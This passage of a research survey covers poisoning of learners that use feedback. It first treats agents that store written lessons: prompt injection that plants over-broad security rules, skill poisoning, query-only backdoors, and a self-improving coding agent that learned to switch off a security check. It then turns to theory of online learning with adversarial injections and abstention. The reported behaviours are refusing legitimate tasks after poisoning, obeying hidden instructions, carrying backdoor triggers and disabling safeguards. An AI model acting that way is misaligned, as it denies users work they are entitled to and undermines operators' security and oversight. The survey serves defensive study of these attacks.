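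Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that when a user rates a response, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may use the feedback for training. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) reports that automated tools filter out sensitive data. Neither source describes a check for coordinated or dishonest ratings. Companies have good reason to keep such checks secret, so their absence from public documents is only weak evidence that they don't exist. Hillel and colleagues contacted major providers about their attack but could not evaluate commercial safeguards.

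Privacy rules can affect which defences are practical. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it. This protects users, but limiting how much training data one person can supply, as Bursztein recommended for Gmail, requires knowing which ratings came from the same account. A provider could apply the limit before removing the ID, or replace the ID with a code that shows only which ratings share an account. It could also set aside rated answers that mostly repeat text from the prompt, which would catch many of the examples in Hillel and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who knew about that filter would have to get the model to produce the false answer without repeating much of the prompt.

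## Agents that turn past episodes into stored rules

An agent can also learn from feedback without changing its weights, by storing written lessons. After an episode (one complete attempt at a task), a person or an automated judge gives a verdict on it. The agent or another model then writes a lesson, such as "When a customer reports a stolen card, freeze the card before ordering a new one". Before each new task, the agent searches for relevant lessons and adds what it finds to its instructions.

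Operators can read stored rules and delete bad ones, which they can't do with weights. But a rule can take effect in the next episode, and other people's episodes don't necessarily dilute it. A single episode can produce a rule, and the rule can be wrong even when the verdict on the episode was correct.

### What a one-bit verdict can teach

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this kind of learning on customer service for a bank. The agent had 97 tasks, each a conversation with a simulated customer, and could search about 700 policy documents. A program judged each episode by comparing the bank's database with the correct final state. The agent tried every task four times and kept its lessons between trials.

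In one condition, the agent was told only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The researchers ran the first condition on only one of their two models.

| Model | Feedback | Success rate over all trials | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict only | 10.3% | 16 |
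| Mistral Large | Verdict and correction | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdict and correction | 39.7% | 62 |

An agent that receives only a verdict of "wrong" learns little about what to do instead. Suppose a request has eight equally plausible resolutions, one of which is right. An agent that only avoids its past failures needs 4.5 attempts on average to find it, while an agent that receives a correction needs at most two. For this reason, when an agent failed and received only a verdict, the memory system let it record what to avoid but not what to do. Without memory, Mistral Large never solved 84 of the tasks. With memory, it solved 5 of those using verdicts and 22 using corrections. But after solving a task, the agent solved it again on the next trial more often with verdicts (88% of the time) than with corrections (65%).

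A verdict of "right" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show which action mattered. The system gave the agent a list of the actions that had changed the database, to help it identify the one that did. Even a full correction doesn't show how widely the lesson applies, so the agent has to guess. The attacks on stored lessons exploit that guess.

Models could also use each other's lessons. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time when it read lessons stored by Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet's success rate rose to 31.4% when it read Mistral's. A mistaken rule could presumably spread the same way to every agent that shares a store.

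The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition once. Their judging program never made a mistake, and they did not study unreliable feedback.

### When feedback is wrong or missing

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, tested unreliable feedback, though on a method that changes the agent's weights. A simulated user gives one score and one comment per task. The agent later attempts the task seven more times in copies of the original workspace, grades those attempts against a checklist it wrote after seeing the user's feedback, and trains on the grades.

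Before training, the small model Gemma4-E4B scored 21.3 out of 100 on research tasks it had not seen. After 320 training tasks, it scored 28.2 with no user feedback, 29.0 with misleading comments on 80% of the tasks, and 29.1 with scores but no comments. Mostly wrong comments therefore did no more harm than no feedback. In a separate check, accurate feedback raised the correlation between the agent's ranking of its own attempts and the true ranking from 0.68 to 0.82, while wrong feedback left it almost unchanged at 0.67. Even with wrong feedback, the agent could build a reasonable checklist from the task description and the files.

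This result is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds. The researchers corrupted only the comments and left the numerical scores accurate. They also introduced errors in random tasks, whereas an attacker could aim all of them at one subject.

Tan and colleagues ran two methods that store lessons as well, but tested them only with accurate feedback. Even with that feedback, the method that writes "skills" (reusable procedures for a kind of task) lowered scores during deployment by 1.1 points on research tasks and 6.5 points on office tasks.

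A stored lesson has no effect unless the agent reads it. The small model Qwen3.5-9B opened its skill files in fewer than 1% of tasks, while the stronger GLM-5.2 opened them in 35% or 80%, depending on which model had written the skills. Similarly, *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit. The paper identifies four channels through which an attacker can get content written to memory, and reports that existing defences against prompt injection (instructions an attacker hides in material the agent reads) don't cover attacks on memory.

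### A correct verdict and an over-broad rule

Some defences against prompt injection learn from past episodes. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) describes an attack on one called SED (Self-Evolving Defense). In SED, an automated judge examines each episode, and if it finds harm, another model writes a security rule. SED stores the rule and gives it to the agent in later episodes where it seems relevant. The published evaluation of SED used the benchmark's answer key to decide which episodes were harmful. No such key exists in deployment, so Noor and Jiang used SED's judge instead.

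The experiments used a simulated Slack workspace from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The attacker hid an instruction in content that the agent read, and the agent obeyed it by adding an outsider to a private channel. The judge correctly labeled the episode harmful. The right lesson was to ignore membership requests from untrusted content, but SED could instead write a rule against membership changes in general. The agent then refused to make these changes even for people who were entitled to request them.

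Both rules fit the episode equally well because it contains a membership change and an untrusted source, and one harmful example cannot show which made it harmful. A more accurate judge would not help, because the judge had already judged this episode correctly.

Nvidia's Nemotron, acting as the agent, completed all 50 legitimate tasks (ten runs of five) when SED's memory was clean. After one poisoned episode, it completed 18 (36%) and refused at least one task in every run. The clean memory already held an episode of ordinary prompt injection, so having security rules in memory does not by itself explain the refusals.

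The agent still completed every unrelated task, and none of 60 prompt injections succeeded. The injection had worked on all six attempts when the agent had no stored rules. This was an availability attack, like the dictionary attack on spam filters, and an operator who measured only security would see nothing wrong.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Success on legitimate tasks fell to 36% in one batch of ten poisoned runs (95% confidence interval 24–50%) and to 52% in another (38–65%). The intervals overlap, and they are probably too narrow because they treat the 50 attempts in each batch as independent, even though the five attempts in a run share one memory. The direction of the effect is much clearer, since all 20 poisoned runs did worse than the clean ones.

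Further poisoned episodes did not broaden the rule. During later harmless use, the success rate recovered to roughly 60–65%, but the rule stayed in memory and kept interfering with requests to add several people at once.

### Attacks that failed and models that resisted

Noor and Jiang also tried five ways of making SED less secure, and all of them failed:

- They tried to get the attacker's instruction copied into a stored rule. The model that writes the rules summarised the episode and left the instruction out.
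- They added extra memories to crowd a useful rule out of the search results. SED ranks rules by relevance, so the useful one stayed near the top.
- They introduced related rules, hoping that the component that organises them would generalise them into something unsafe. It kept the protection or strengthened it.
- They planted false reports of harm in the output of the agent's tools. The judge believed none of the ten reports, but it did detect real harmful actions.
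- They split a harmful result into steps that each looked harmless. The judge recognised the combined harm in all three tests.

These tests are small. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, and three with up to about 63%. But the tests do suggest that faking harm is difficult, so the attacker needs the agent to actually do something harmful.

Models differed in whether they followed the hidden instruction. Nemotron followed it in 7 of 8 Slack tests and all 8 banking tests, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b followed it in 7 Slack tests and 6 banking tests. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never followed it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted all 16 attempts in a separate banking test. If the agent ignores the instruction, no harmful episode occurs for SED to learn from, so the attack works only on agents that follow such instructions, which are also the ones that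 most need a defence like SED.

The same error can arise without an attacker. SED's judge sometimes marked legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding an internal colleague or summarising a restricted channel for someone with access to it. SED could then write a restrictive rule from an episode where nothing had gone wrong. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens. The error does not depend on prompt injection, so a model that resists hidden instructions could still make it. A hostile user who learned which legitimate requests the judge tends to mark as harmful might be able to cause the error on purpose, though nobody has tried this.

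### Matched examples and breadth tests

One of two remedies Noor and Jiang tested gives the model that writes the rules a harmless episode to compare with the harmful one. In both episodes someone joins a channel, but in the harmless one the user asked for it directly. A rule against all membership changes no longer fits both examples, but a rule about untrusted requests does. The idea comes from an earlier defence, Membrane, which stores harmful cases with similar harmless ones.

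The other remedy tests each rule before SED stores it:

1. A model reads the proposed rule and the attack, and writes eight legitimate requests of the same general kind.
2. A fixed check looks for rules that forbid adding, inviting or granting access without an exception for requests from the user. A model also checks whether the rule would block any of the eight requests.
3. If the rule is too broad, the rule-writing model narrows it, with at most two attempts.
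4. SED stores the new version if it still catches the original attack and is no longer too broad. If neither attempt achieves this, SED keeps the narrowest version that catches the attack.

The table shows how many legitimate tasks succeeded. The researchers compared each remedy only with runs from the same batch, so the poisoned Nemotron runs shown here are the batch that fell to 52%.

| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
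|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no remedy | 52% | 44% |
| Matched harmless example | 82% | 72% |
| Breadth test | 88% | 60% |
| Clean memory | 100% | 100% |

No prompt injection succeeded in any of these conditions. Both remedies helped on both models, but neither was consistently better. The gap on Nemotron is only three tasks out of 50. The gpt-oss figures cover only the two tasks that model could reliably complete with a clean memory. Ten runs of two tasks cannot produce 44% or 72%, so it is unclear how many attempts these percentages represent.

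Requests to add several people at once succeeded in 8 of 10 Nemotron runs with the breadth test, compared with 3 of 10 with the matched example. The agent may not infer from one harmless example of adding a single person that adding a group is also fine.

SED proposed 25 rules in the ten runs with the breadth test. Fifteen were already narrow enough, the test led to successful rewrites of nine, and one stayed too broad. Even when the stored rule contained the right exception, the agent still refused some requests that looked like the attack because it applied the rule too cautiously. Testing only the rule's wording would not catch these refusals.

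The breadth test resembles the spam defence RONI, but RONI used a fixed set of test messages. Noor and Jiang's method generates new test cases for each proposed rule, so it tests for damage where the rule applies. The fixed check and the types of test request were both designed around channel membership, so an operator would have to extend them to cover payments or file access.

Membrane's own results, as Noor and Jiang report them, also suggest that poisoning such a memory mainly causes wrongful refusals. Poisoning 20% of the data raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%, but the success rate of attacks only from 2.1% to 2.5%.

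### Over-general lessons from correct solutions

An agent can also over-generalise from cases that contain no attack. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied agents that review recent conversations, write general rules and share them across sessions. The attacker is an ordinary user who describes unusual problems, with solutions that suit those problems but fail on most others. With each case, the attacker warns that handling it differently would have terrible consequences.

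In one example, the agent read about trips that ended in disaster because nobody had checked the weather. It adopted a rule to check the forecast before every travel booking, and later checked it for an indoor business meeting. One unnecessary check does little harm, but the agent would repeat it for every booking.

The warnings did most of the work. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against GPT-4o, depending on what the attacker supplied.

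| What the attacker supplied | Mathematics | Medicine | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 9% | 5% | 7% |
| Problem and solution | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| Problem, solution and warning | 59% | 52% | 72% |

Correct but unrepresentative cases therefore had only a modest effect on their own. Some of the cases also don't fully match their description. In one medical example, the proposed diagnosis is wrong and the warning gives the right one.

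With the full attack, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% to 40% in mathematics and from 87% to 43% in medicine. In the tool-use test, the average number of steps per task rose from 1.2 to 2.9. The accuracy of the newer GPT-5.4, running in an agent called OpenClaw, fell from 99% to 29% in mathematics but only from 93% to 69% in medicine. A model that has learned to ignore hidden commands might still be vulnerable to this attack, because the cases don't contain any.

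The attack succeeded more often when the agent summarised the attacker's cases into general rules. When the agent could consult those cases but did not write rules from them, the success rate fell from 52% to 34% in medicine and by less in the other two areas.

The attack had little effect when most of the cases that the agent summarised together were ordinary. It worked best when all of them came from the attacker, which might be hard to arrange on a busy service with a shared memory. SED writes a rule after each harmful episode, so ordinary cases do not dilute the attacker's.

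Using a model to audit the inputs and memories for harmful or false content reduced the attack's success rate in mathematics from 59% to 40%. Four other attacks on agents succeeded less than 15% of the time under the same audit. Searching for more varied cases before storing a rule reduced the rate in mathematics to 37%, and having several agents debate the rule reduced it to 29%. Like the breadth test, the search looks for situations in which the rule would be wrong.

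These results may not carry over to other systems. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) tested OEP on two systems that learn skills, and its success rate ranged from 0% to 21%. They were presenting a rival attack and had to adapt OEP to a different kind of memory, so their figures do not refute the original ones.

### Poisoned skills

SkillPoison is close to a pure correct-label attack. The attacker chooses the 15 successful episodes that a system uses to write a skill, and cannot change what the agent did or whether it passed verification. But the attacker can attach notes to those episodes that attribute the success to a particular behaviour. The system then tends to write a skill that recommends the behaviour everywhere, including where that behaviour leads to wrong answers. Ordinary users can rarely choose or annotate a system's training episodes.

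Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on two learning systems across three kinds of task, and the attacks' success rates ranged from 18% to 96%. The rate was highest when the agent had to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The agent's accuracy on that task fell from 79% to 4%, and an operator would quickly notice that it was getting nearly every yes-or-no question wrong.

Tests without the notes give mixed evidence on whether choosing correct cases is enough to do harm. In a test of logical inference, accuracy was 94% with no attack, 24% with the full attack, and 96% with the chosen episodes but no notes, so the choice alone did no harm. In a programming test, accuracy fell from 54% with no attack to 45% with the chosen episodes alone, and adding the notes lowered it only to 44%.

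*Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (Luo, Wang and Shu, 2026) assumes an attacker who can only send requests and read the replies. The requests lead the agent to take an extra action whenever a trigger is present, and to explain the pattern as it works. The learning system then writes the pattern into a skill. The agent also completes the requested task, so a correct verdict on the task may not reveal the extra action. The experiments used harmless actions, such as writing a code into a spreadsheet cell.

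With a Qwen model, the backdoor worked on 46% of triggered tasks in one learning system and 51% in another. Writing the rule directly into the skill gave a success rate of 52%, so an attacker would have gained little from access to the skill file. With GPT-5.5, the backdoor worked on about 70% of triggered tasks in both systems. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was three to five points lower than after learning without an attack.

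Each skill came from 40 episodes. When only five of them contained the trigger, the backdoor worked 39% of the time, and five later updates from harmless episodes did not remove it. Using the safety-trained versions of two OpenAI models reduced the success rate from 54% to 43% for the smaller model but raised it from 48% to 52% for the larger one. Luo and colleagues chose all the episodes themselves, whereas an attacker on a live service could not control which episodes the system used or how many came from other people.

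Some coding agents rewrite their own instructions and tools after scoring themselves on practice problems. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) gave such agents problems that they could pass only by switching off a security check. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, then also switched off the check in ordinary tasks that didn't require it. The poisoning often survived further rounds of self-improvement on clean problems. Another agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, learned the habit only after the researchers changed one of its internal prompts. The original prompt may have protected the agent by asking for improvements to general coding ability instead of fixes for particular problems.

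### Automated judges and human reviewers

None of the experiments in the table below used human verdicts.

| Study | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|
| Tablan and colleagues | A program that checked the bank's database |
| Tan and colleagues | A language model with a hidden marking scheme, acting as the user |
| Noor and Jiang | A language model acting as the judge |
| Wang and colleagues (OEP) | The agent's own checks, plus an auditing model in some tests |
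| Zhang and colleagues; Luo and colleagues | Automated benchmark scoring |
| Roesner and Kohno | Automated software tests |

Noor and Jiang's main result suggests that replacing the automated judge with a person would not be enough to prevent this attack. The judge labeled the poisoned episode correctly, and a careful person would have given it the same label. If the system recorded only that label, the rule-writing model would have had the same information and could have written the same over-broad rule.

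A person might prevent the broad rule by explaining the verdict. The comment "the request came from a web page, not from the user" would rule it out, much as a matched example does. Tablan and colleagues show that richer feedback can teach an agent more, but their corrections listed the right actions without giving reasons. None of these studies tested whether explanations from people keep rules narrow.

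We can infer much less about mistakes by human reviewers. SED's judge sometimes mistook a request to add a colleague for an attack. A reviewer who knows the organisation might recognise the colleague, but a hurried one might flag anything that involves a private channel. People might also be easier or harder than the judge to fool with false reports of harm. Tan and colleagues' simulated user normally answers after every task, but many real users would not.

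What reviewers check may matter as much as whether they are human. A reviewer who checks only the requested change to a spreadsheet would approve an episode from Luo and colleagues' attack, but could find the extra entry by comparing the whole file with the original. Reviewers could also read the proposed rules, of which Noor and Jiang's ten runs produced only 25. A ban on all membership changes is easier to recognise as a mistake when it is written as a rule than when it is one possible reading of a correctly judged episode.

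## What can be proved about learners on contaminated streams

A proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including untried attacks that might work better than the one tested in an experiment. Several such proofs exist for learners whose stream contains an attacker's cases, but few of the assumptions hold for spam filters and fraud teams.

### Poisoning as a control problem

Control engineers study how to steer a changing system with a sequence of inputs. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, and Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treated the poisoning of an online learner in a similar way. The state θ(t) is the current model, the input z(t) is the next training case, and the learner's update rule f turns one state into the next:

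θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), z(t))

The attacker chooses inputs to minimize Σ g(θ(t), z(t)), where g adds a penalty for each input to a penalty for a model that is far from what the attacker wants.

In the dilution example, 150 harmless events were enough to make a filter stop blocking a region. The state is the region's counts of harmful and harmless labels. If a harmless event costs the attacker $1 and a delivered harmful one earns $5, an attacker who looks only one step ahead never sends a harmless event, because it costs money and earns nothing. One who plans ahead spends the $150, waits for the filter to retrain, and profits from the 31st harmful event onwards. Such planning gains the attacker nothing against the simple centroid detectors.

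*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) analyses a "student" model that learns from a "teacher" while an attacker alters the teacher's labels. It proves that, for simple linear learners, accuracy can drop suddenly once the attack passes a critical strength. For example, suppose each label is a number and the attacker multiplies it by 1 − 2a, where a is the strength of the attack. The student learns to multiply its answers by the same factor. If only the sign of the answer matters, every decision is right while a is below 0.5 and wrong once a is above it, so an operator who tracked only accuracy would get no warning before the drop. Because this attacker changes labels, the result is more relevant to hostile ratings than to attacks that use correct labels.

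A defender can use the same equations to look for a certificate, which is an upper limit on the damage any attack strategy can do. The ν/(1 − ν) limit on how far an attacker can move a centroid is a simple example. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping Up with Dynamic Attackers*, developed a method for computing such limits against attackers who watch the model and adapt. They derived the limits for estimating an average and for two-class classification, and also applied the method to reward learning from human feedback. Such a certificate allows for some wrong labels but assumes a limit on what the attacker can contribute, and its guarantee doesn't hold if the operator sets that limit too low.

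### A learner that may abstain

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, put no limit on the attacker's share of the stream. Before the first round, nature or the attacker fixes a distribution of clean cases and a true rule that labels every possible case. The learner knows what family the rule belongs to, but not which rule it is. Each of the T rounds then has four steps:

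1. The attacker decides whether to inject a case, without seeing the clean case that would otherwise arrive.
2. The learner receives either the attacker's case or a random clean one, and nobody ever tells it which.
3. The learner predicts a label or abstains.
4. The learner sees the correct label.

A wrong prediction always counts as a mistake. An abstention counts against the learner if the case was clean, but not if it was injected. The learner is never told which cases were clean, so it cannot calculate its own score.

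Learning a single threshold shows how much abstention helps. Suppose a filter gives each message a risk score between 0 and 1, and a message is harmful exactly when its score is above some unknown threshold. So far, the highest score of a harmless message is 0.41 and the lowest score of a harmful one is 0.58. A message at 0.35 must be harmless, but one at 0.50 could be either.

If the filter has to classify every message, an attacker can keep sending messages that score in the middle of the gap where the threshold could still lie. The filter has no evidence for either label, so it is wrong about half the time. Each correct label then halves the gap, and the attacker can repeat the attack in what remains. In theory this never ends, but if scores are recorded to six decimal places, it ends after about 20 messages, because there are only about a million possible thresholds and each message halves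 them. A rule with 1,000 adjustable numbers of that precision could allow up to about 20,000 such mistakes.

A filter that abstains inside the gap never makes a mistake. The attacker's messages, once correctly labeled, can only narrow the gap. The filter also abstains on few clean messages. The latest of n clean messages can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the threshold than every other clean message on its side. At most two of the n messages meet this condition, and clean messages arrive in random order, so the chance that the latest is one of them is at most 2/n. Over 10,000 clean messages, the filter therefore abstains fewer than 19 times on average. Choosing when clean messages arrive doesn't help the attacker, who can't choose what they contain.

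### Learning from mistakes

Abstaining whenever there is any doubt works badly for richer families of rules. If harmful scores can form two separate ranges, the second range could lie in any stretch of scores where only harmless messages have appeared so far, so the filter would abstain almost everywhere.

Goel and colleagues describe a better strategy for this case. If the nearest labelled scores on either side of a new message have the same label, the filter predicts that label. Otherwise it abstains. Each mistake reveals a previously unseen range or break between ranges, so with k ranges the filter makes at most k mistakes.

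The VC dimension, d, measures the complexity of a family of rules. It is the largest number of cases to which the family can give every possible combination of labels. Thresholds have d = 1, because no threshold makes a message at 0.3 harmful and one at 0.7 harmless. Rules with a single harmful range have d = 2, and rules with up to k harmful ranges have d = 2k.

Their general learner must be given the distribution of clean cases, but not their labels. It keeps track of the rules that remain possible and calculates the probability that those rules can still label k random clean cases in every combination. When a new case arrives, the learner calculates what this probability would become under each label. If it would stay high under both, the learner abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave the probability higher. If that prediction is wrong, the probability falls by at least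 40%, which limits how many mistakes the learner can make. It makes on the order of d² log T mistakes and abstains on the order of d times on clean cases.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved this in November 2026. The older learner works through the values of k one at a time, and starts a new allowance of mistakes for each. The new one combines them in a single measure of uncertainty:

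Θ = Σ βᵏρₖ, for k from 0 to d

Here ρₖ is the probability that k random clean cases are completely undecided, and β is a number that the operator chooses. The measure starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1 while the true rule is still possible. Each mistake cuts it by at least a quarter, so the number of mistakes M satisfies

M ≤ d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3)

The learner abstains only when each label would leave more than three-quarters of Θ, and a clean case meets this condition with probability at most 2/β. With β = T, the learner therefore abstains on at most two clean cases on average over the whole stream.

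For d = 10, the theorem's limit is 480 mistakes over a million rounds and 320 over 10,000. In the Worldline data, 0.2% of payments were fraudulent, so a filter that approved everything would make about 2,000 mistakes on a million clean payments, but only about 20 on 10,000. The guarantee is therefore useful only on long streams or when the attacker injects many cases.

A limit on the total number of mistakes does not protect any particular case. Edelman and Goel (2026) make this point in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* when they explain why abstention helps. Earlier work had shown that correct-label attacks can defeat learners that separate two classes with a straight line. Those attacks use many injected cases to cause one error on a chosen target. If the learner abstains or answers correctly on the injected cases, that error hardly changes its total. The error can still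 be serious for the target, such as a company whose bid lands in the customer's spam folder.

### When nobody knows what clean traffic looks like

Operators rarely know the clean distribution. Edelman and Goel note that the 2023 learner requires exact answers to any question about that distribution, and that estimating those answers in the obvious way would take a number of clean samples that grows like T raised to a multiple of d. An operator would also have to know that those samples were clean.

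The learner could instead estimate the uncertainty from its own history, by hiding one label at a time and checking whether the others determine it. Blanchard and colleagues show that an attacker can defeat this by sending many copies of a case the learner has already seen. Each copy's label follows from the others, so almost every label in the history seems to be determined by the rest, even though the learner knows no more about clean cases than before. They solve this by counting the undecided groups of cases without dividing by the length of the history, so that adding copies cannot lower the result.

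Goel and colleagues had found learners for this setting in only two cases, families with d = 1 and rectangular rules such as "amount between $50 and $200 and time between 1 and 4 a.m." For d = 1, mistakes and clean abstentions were each of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. Edelman and Goel then proved that no learner can do fundamentally better without knowing the distribution.

For 10,000 rounds, the construction has about 100 blocks of 100 cases. The cases in each block come from 100 new kinds, exactly one of them harmful. One block, picked at random, contains the clean cases, and the attacker injected all the others. A learner that predicts "harmless" for an unfamiliar kind is wrong about 1% of the time. If it abstains, there is a 1% chance that the case was clean. Either choice adds about 0.01 to the expected loss each round until the harmful kind appears, so the total over the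 stream is on the order of 100.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every family with a finite VC dimension d. If the learner balances mistakes against clean abstentions, each grows roughly as T^0.75 over T rounds. The November paper lowered this rate and described the best possible trade-off. For any 0 ≤ α < 1, a learner can keep mistakes to order T^α and clean abstentions to order dT^(1−α), and no learner can improve on both at once by more than a constant factor. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, an operator could choose 1,000 mistakes with 1,000d clean abstentions, or 100 mistakes with 10,000d.

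These results assume that the attacker fixes the injected cases and their timing in advance. A fraudster who sees a refused payment and changes the next one breaks that assumption. When the clean distribution is known, the guarantees also hold against such adaptive attackers. When it is unknown, they hold only for some families of classifiers, including linear ones, and the limits on mistakes are much weaker. For a linear classifier with p features, Blanchard and colleagues' limit includes a term of order p⁵ log⁵ T, where T is the number of rounds. With two features and a million rounds, that term is about 16 million if constants are ignored, more than the number of rounds. The theorem therefore describes how errors grow on extremely long streams but gives no useful limit at this scale.

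### Labels that are sometimes wrong

All these guarantees assume perfect labels. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025), a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, relaxes this assumption for thresholds when the learner knows the clean distribution. In its noisy setting, each label is wrong with a fixed probability η below one half, independently of the others. The attacker still chooses cases but cannot influence which labels are wrong. The thesis also corrects inaccuracies in the 2023 proofs.

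A single label can no longer rule out a threshold. The learner therefore collects

M = 16 ln T / (1 − 2η)²

labels from the middle third of the gap, and discards the thresholds that make clearly more errors than the best one. It then repeats the process in the smaller gap. On average it departs from the true rule at most once over the whole stream, and clean abstentions are of order log² T.

The constants are large. With 10% of labels wrong and a million rounds, M is about 345, and the guarantee allows about 28,000 clean abstentions. With perfect labels, the guarantee would allow about 27. Over 10,000 rounds, the noisy-label guarantee allows more than 5,500 clean abstentions, which is over half the stream.

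Real reviewers' errors are also harder to correct than random ones. A message that confuses one reviewer will probably confuse the next, so an attacker who keeps sending similar messages gets the same wrong label repeatedly, and collecting more labels would not average out the error.

### Choosing which labels to request

The learners described so far receive labels without asking for them. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that request labels for cases in a pool. The attacker can change both cases and labels, but only in up to a fixed share η of the pool.

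The learner attaches a reliability level to each prediction. To judge a payment, it finds the rule with the fewest training errors among those that call the payment genuine, and then among those that call it fraudulent. With 1,000 training cases, the best "genuine" rule might make no errors and the best "fraudulent" rule 31. If the payment were really fraudulent, the true rule would make at least 31 errors, so the attacker must have altered at least 31 cases. The learner therefore predicts "genuine" with a reliability of 3%, meaning the prediction is correct if the attacker altered no more than 30 cases. This guarantee holds even if the attacker aimed every alteration at this one payment, though the attacker can lower the reliability level.

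How often the learner can give a useful guarantee depends on the rules it can learn. Balcan and colleagues calculate that 1% poisoning still leaves reliable predictions on over 80% of cases for linear classifiers on evenly spread data with nine features. With 100 features, the same formula gives about 34%.

The active version goes through the pool in order and keeps every rule that makes at most ηm errors on the labels requested so far, where m is the size of the pool. It asks for a label only when the remaining rules disagree. The number of requests is of order

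θ(ηm + d)

apart from logarithmic factors. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how many cases a group of nearly correct rules can disagree about.

The attacker can predict which labels this learner will request, so the first ηm requests could all be for corrupted cases. If an attacker sends ten of the day's 200,000 payments, ηm is 10. If the operator wants protection against 1% poisoning, ηm rises to 2,000, and a team that reviews 100 payments a day could spend 20 days reviewing only corrupted cases.

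Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs*, found a similar relation for fake accounts on a social network. The attacker can create as many fake accounts as there are real ones and connect them to each other in any way, but can link them to at most b real accounts. Without labels, a learner cannot tell which accounts are real, because the fake network could be an exact copy of the real one.

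If fake accounts make up a sizeable part of the network, the algorithm needs roughly b/ε labels to find them, where b is the number of real accounts the attacker reaches. The number of errors is then a fraction ε of the number of fake accounts. For example, if the attacker reaches 1,000 real accounts, the operator would have to check about 10,000 accounts for an error of 10%, ignoring logarithmic factors. Every check must be correct, and the real network must be well connected, so that any large group of real accounts has many more than b neighbours outside it. Otherwise an isolated community of real users could look like a cluster of fakes.

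### Where review systems break the assumptions

| Guarantee | Label errors allowed | Labels the learner needs | Limit on review work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, known distribution | None | After predictions | None |
| Blanchard and colleagues, unknown distribution | None | After every case, or only after predictions in a second version | None |
| Heinzler | Random, at a fixed rate | After abstentions | None |
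| Balcan and colleagues, active learner | Up to a fixed share of the pool | Only those it requests | Grows with the attacker's share |
| Bressan and colleagues | None | Only those it requests | Grows with the real accounts the attacker reaches |

Some of these learners don't need labels after an abstention, but they do need feedback on every wrong prediction. Fraud teams often check mainly the cases on which the model abstains. Without feedback on a mistake, the learner keeps the same rules and can make the same mistake again, so the limit on mistakes no longer holds. Cardholders' complaints would reveal only some of the mistakes that reviewers don't check.

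Blanchard and colleagues motivate their model with a processor that predicts which way a program will branch and starts work on that branch early. Running the program soon shows whether the prediction was right, and if the processor abstains, it only has to wait. This example fits the model's assumptions much better than human review does.

The more cautious threshold learner suits reviewers better, because it learns only from cases on which it abstains. In the theory, abstaining on an injected case carries no penalty, but a reviewer takes as long over that case as over any other. An attacker can therefore overload the review queue, for example by sending 600 messages from inside the gap to a team that can check 100. Clean messages then wait without labels, and the argument that limited clean abstentions to 2/n no longer applies, because it depends on the filter having learned from every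 earlier clean message.

Concept drift also undermines the proofs, because nearly all the guarantees for streams require a fixed distribution of clean cases and a fixed true rule. Blanchard and colleagues relax the first requirement for attackers who plan in advance, if the learner sees every label. An attacker may then even choose the clean cases, as long as they arrive in random order. Under drift, the order is not random, because new kinds of fraud come after old ones.

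Most of these proofs also require the correct labels to agree with one rule that the learner can represent, which a reviewer can't guarantee. In the dilution example, the filter saw the same features in 90 harmful events and 810 harmless ones. Every label was correct, but no rule based on those features fits them all, so those proofs don't apply. Balcan and colleagues extend their method to data that no rule fits perfectly. The attacker can then cause a mistake only if every low-error rule in the family would also make it. Letting the diluted region through is such a mistake, because a rule that blocked it would get 810 of the 900 labels wrong.

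## Choosing review cases so that attackers have less say

An attacker who can predict which cases a system will send to reviewers can build inputs that it will send. Operators can make this harder by using uncertainty to choose only some of the cases. In 2017, Miller and colleagues tested such a mixed rule against the attacker described earlier, who adds one point on the classifier's dividing line before each label.

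### Mixing selection rules

Before each label, the mixed rule makes a random choice:

- With probability p, it picks the case with the highest expected utility.
- Otherwise it picks the case nearest the dividing line, as uncertainty sampling does.

To calculate a case's expected utility, the system retrains the classifier with each label the reviewer might give. Each time, it estimates how much probability the new classifier would give to the right answers across all the data. It then averages these estimates, giving more weight to the more likely label. The rule can also pick a random case in the first step, but the results that Miller and colleagues discuss appear to come from using expected utility.

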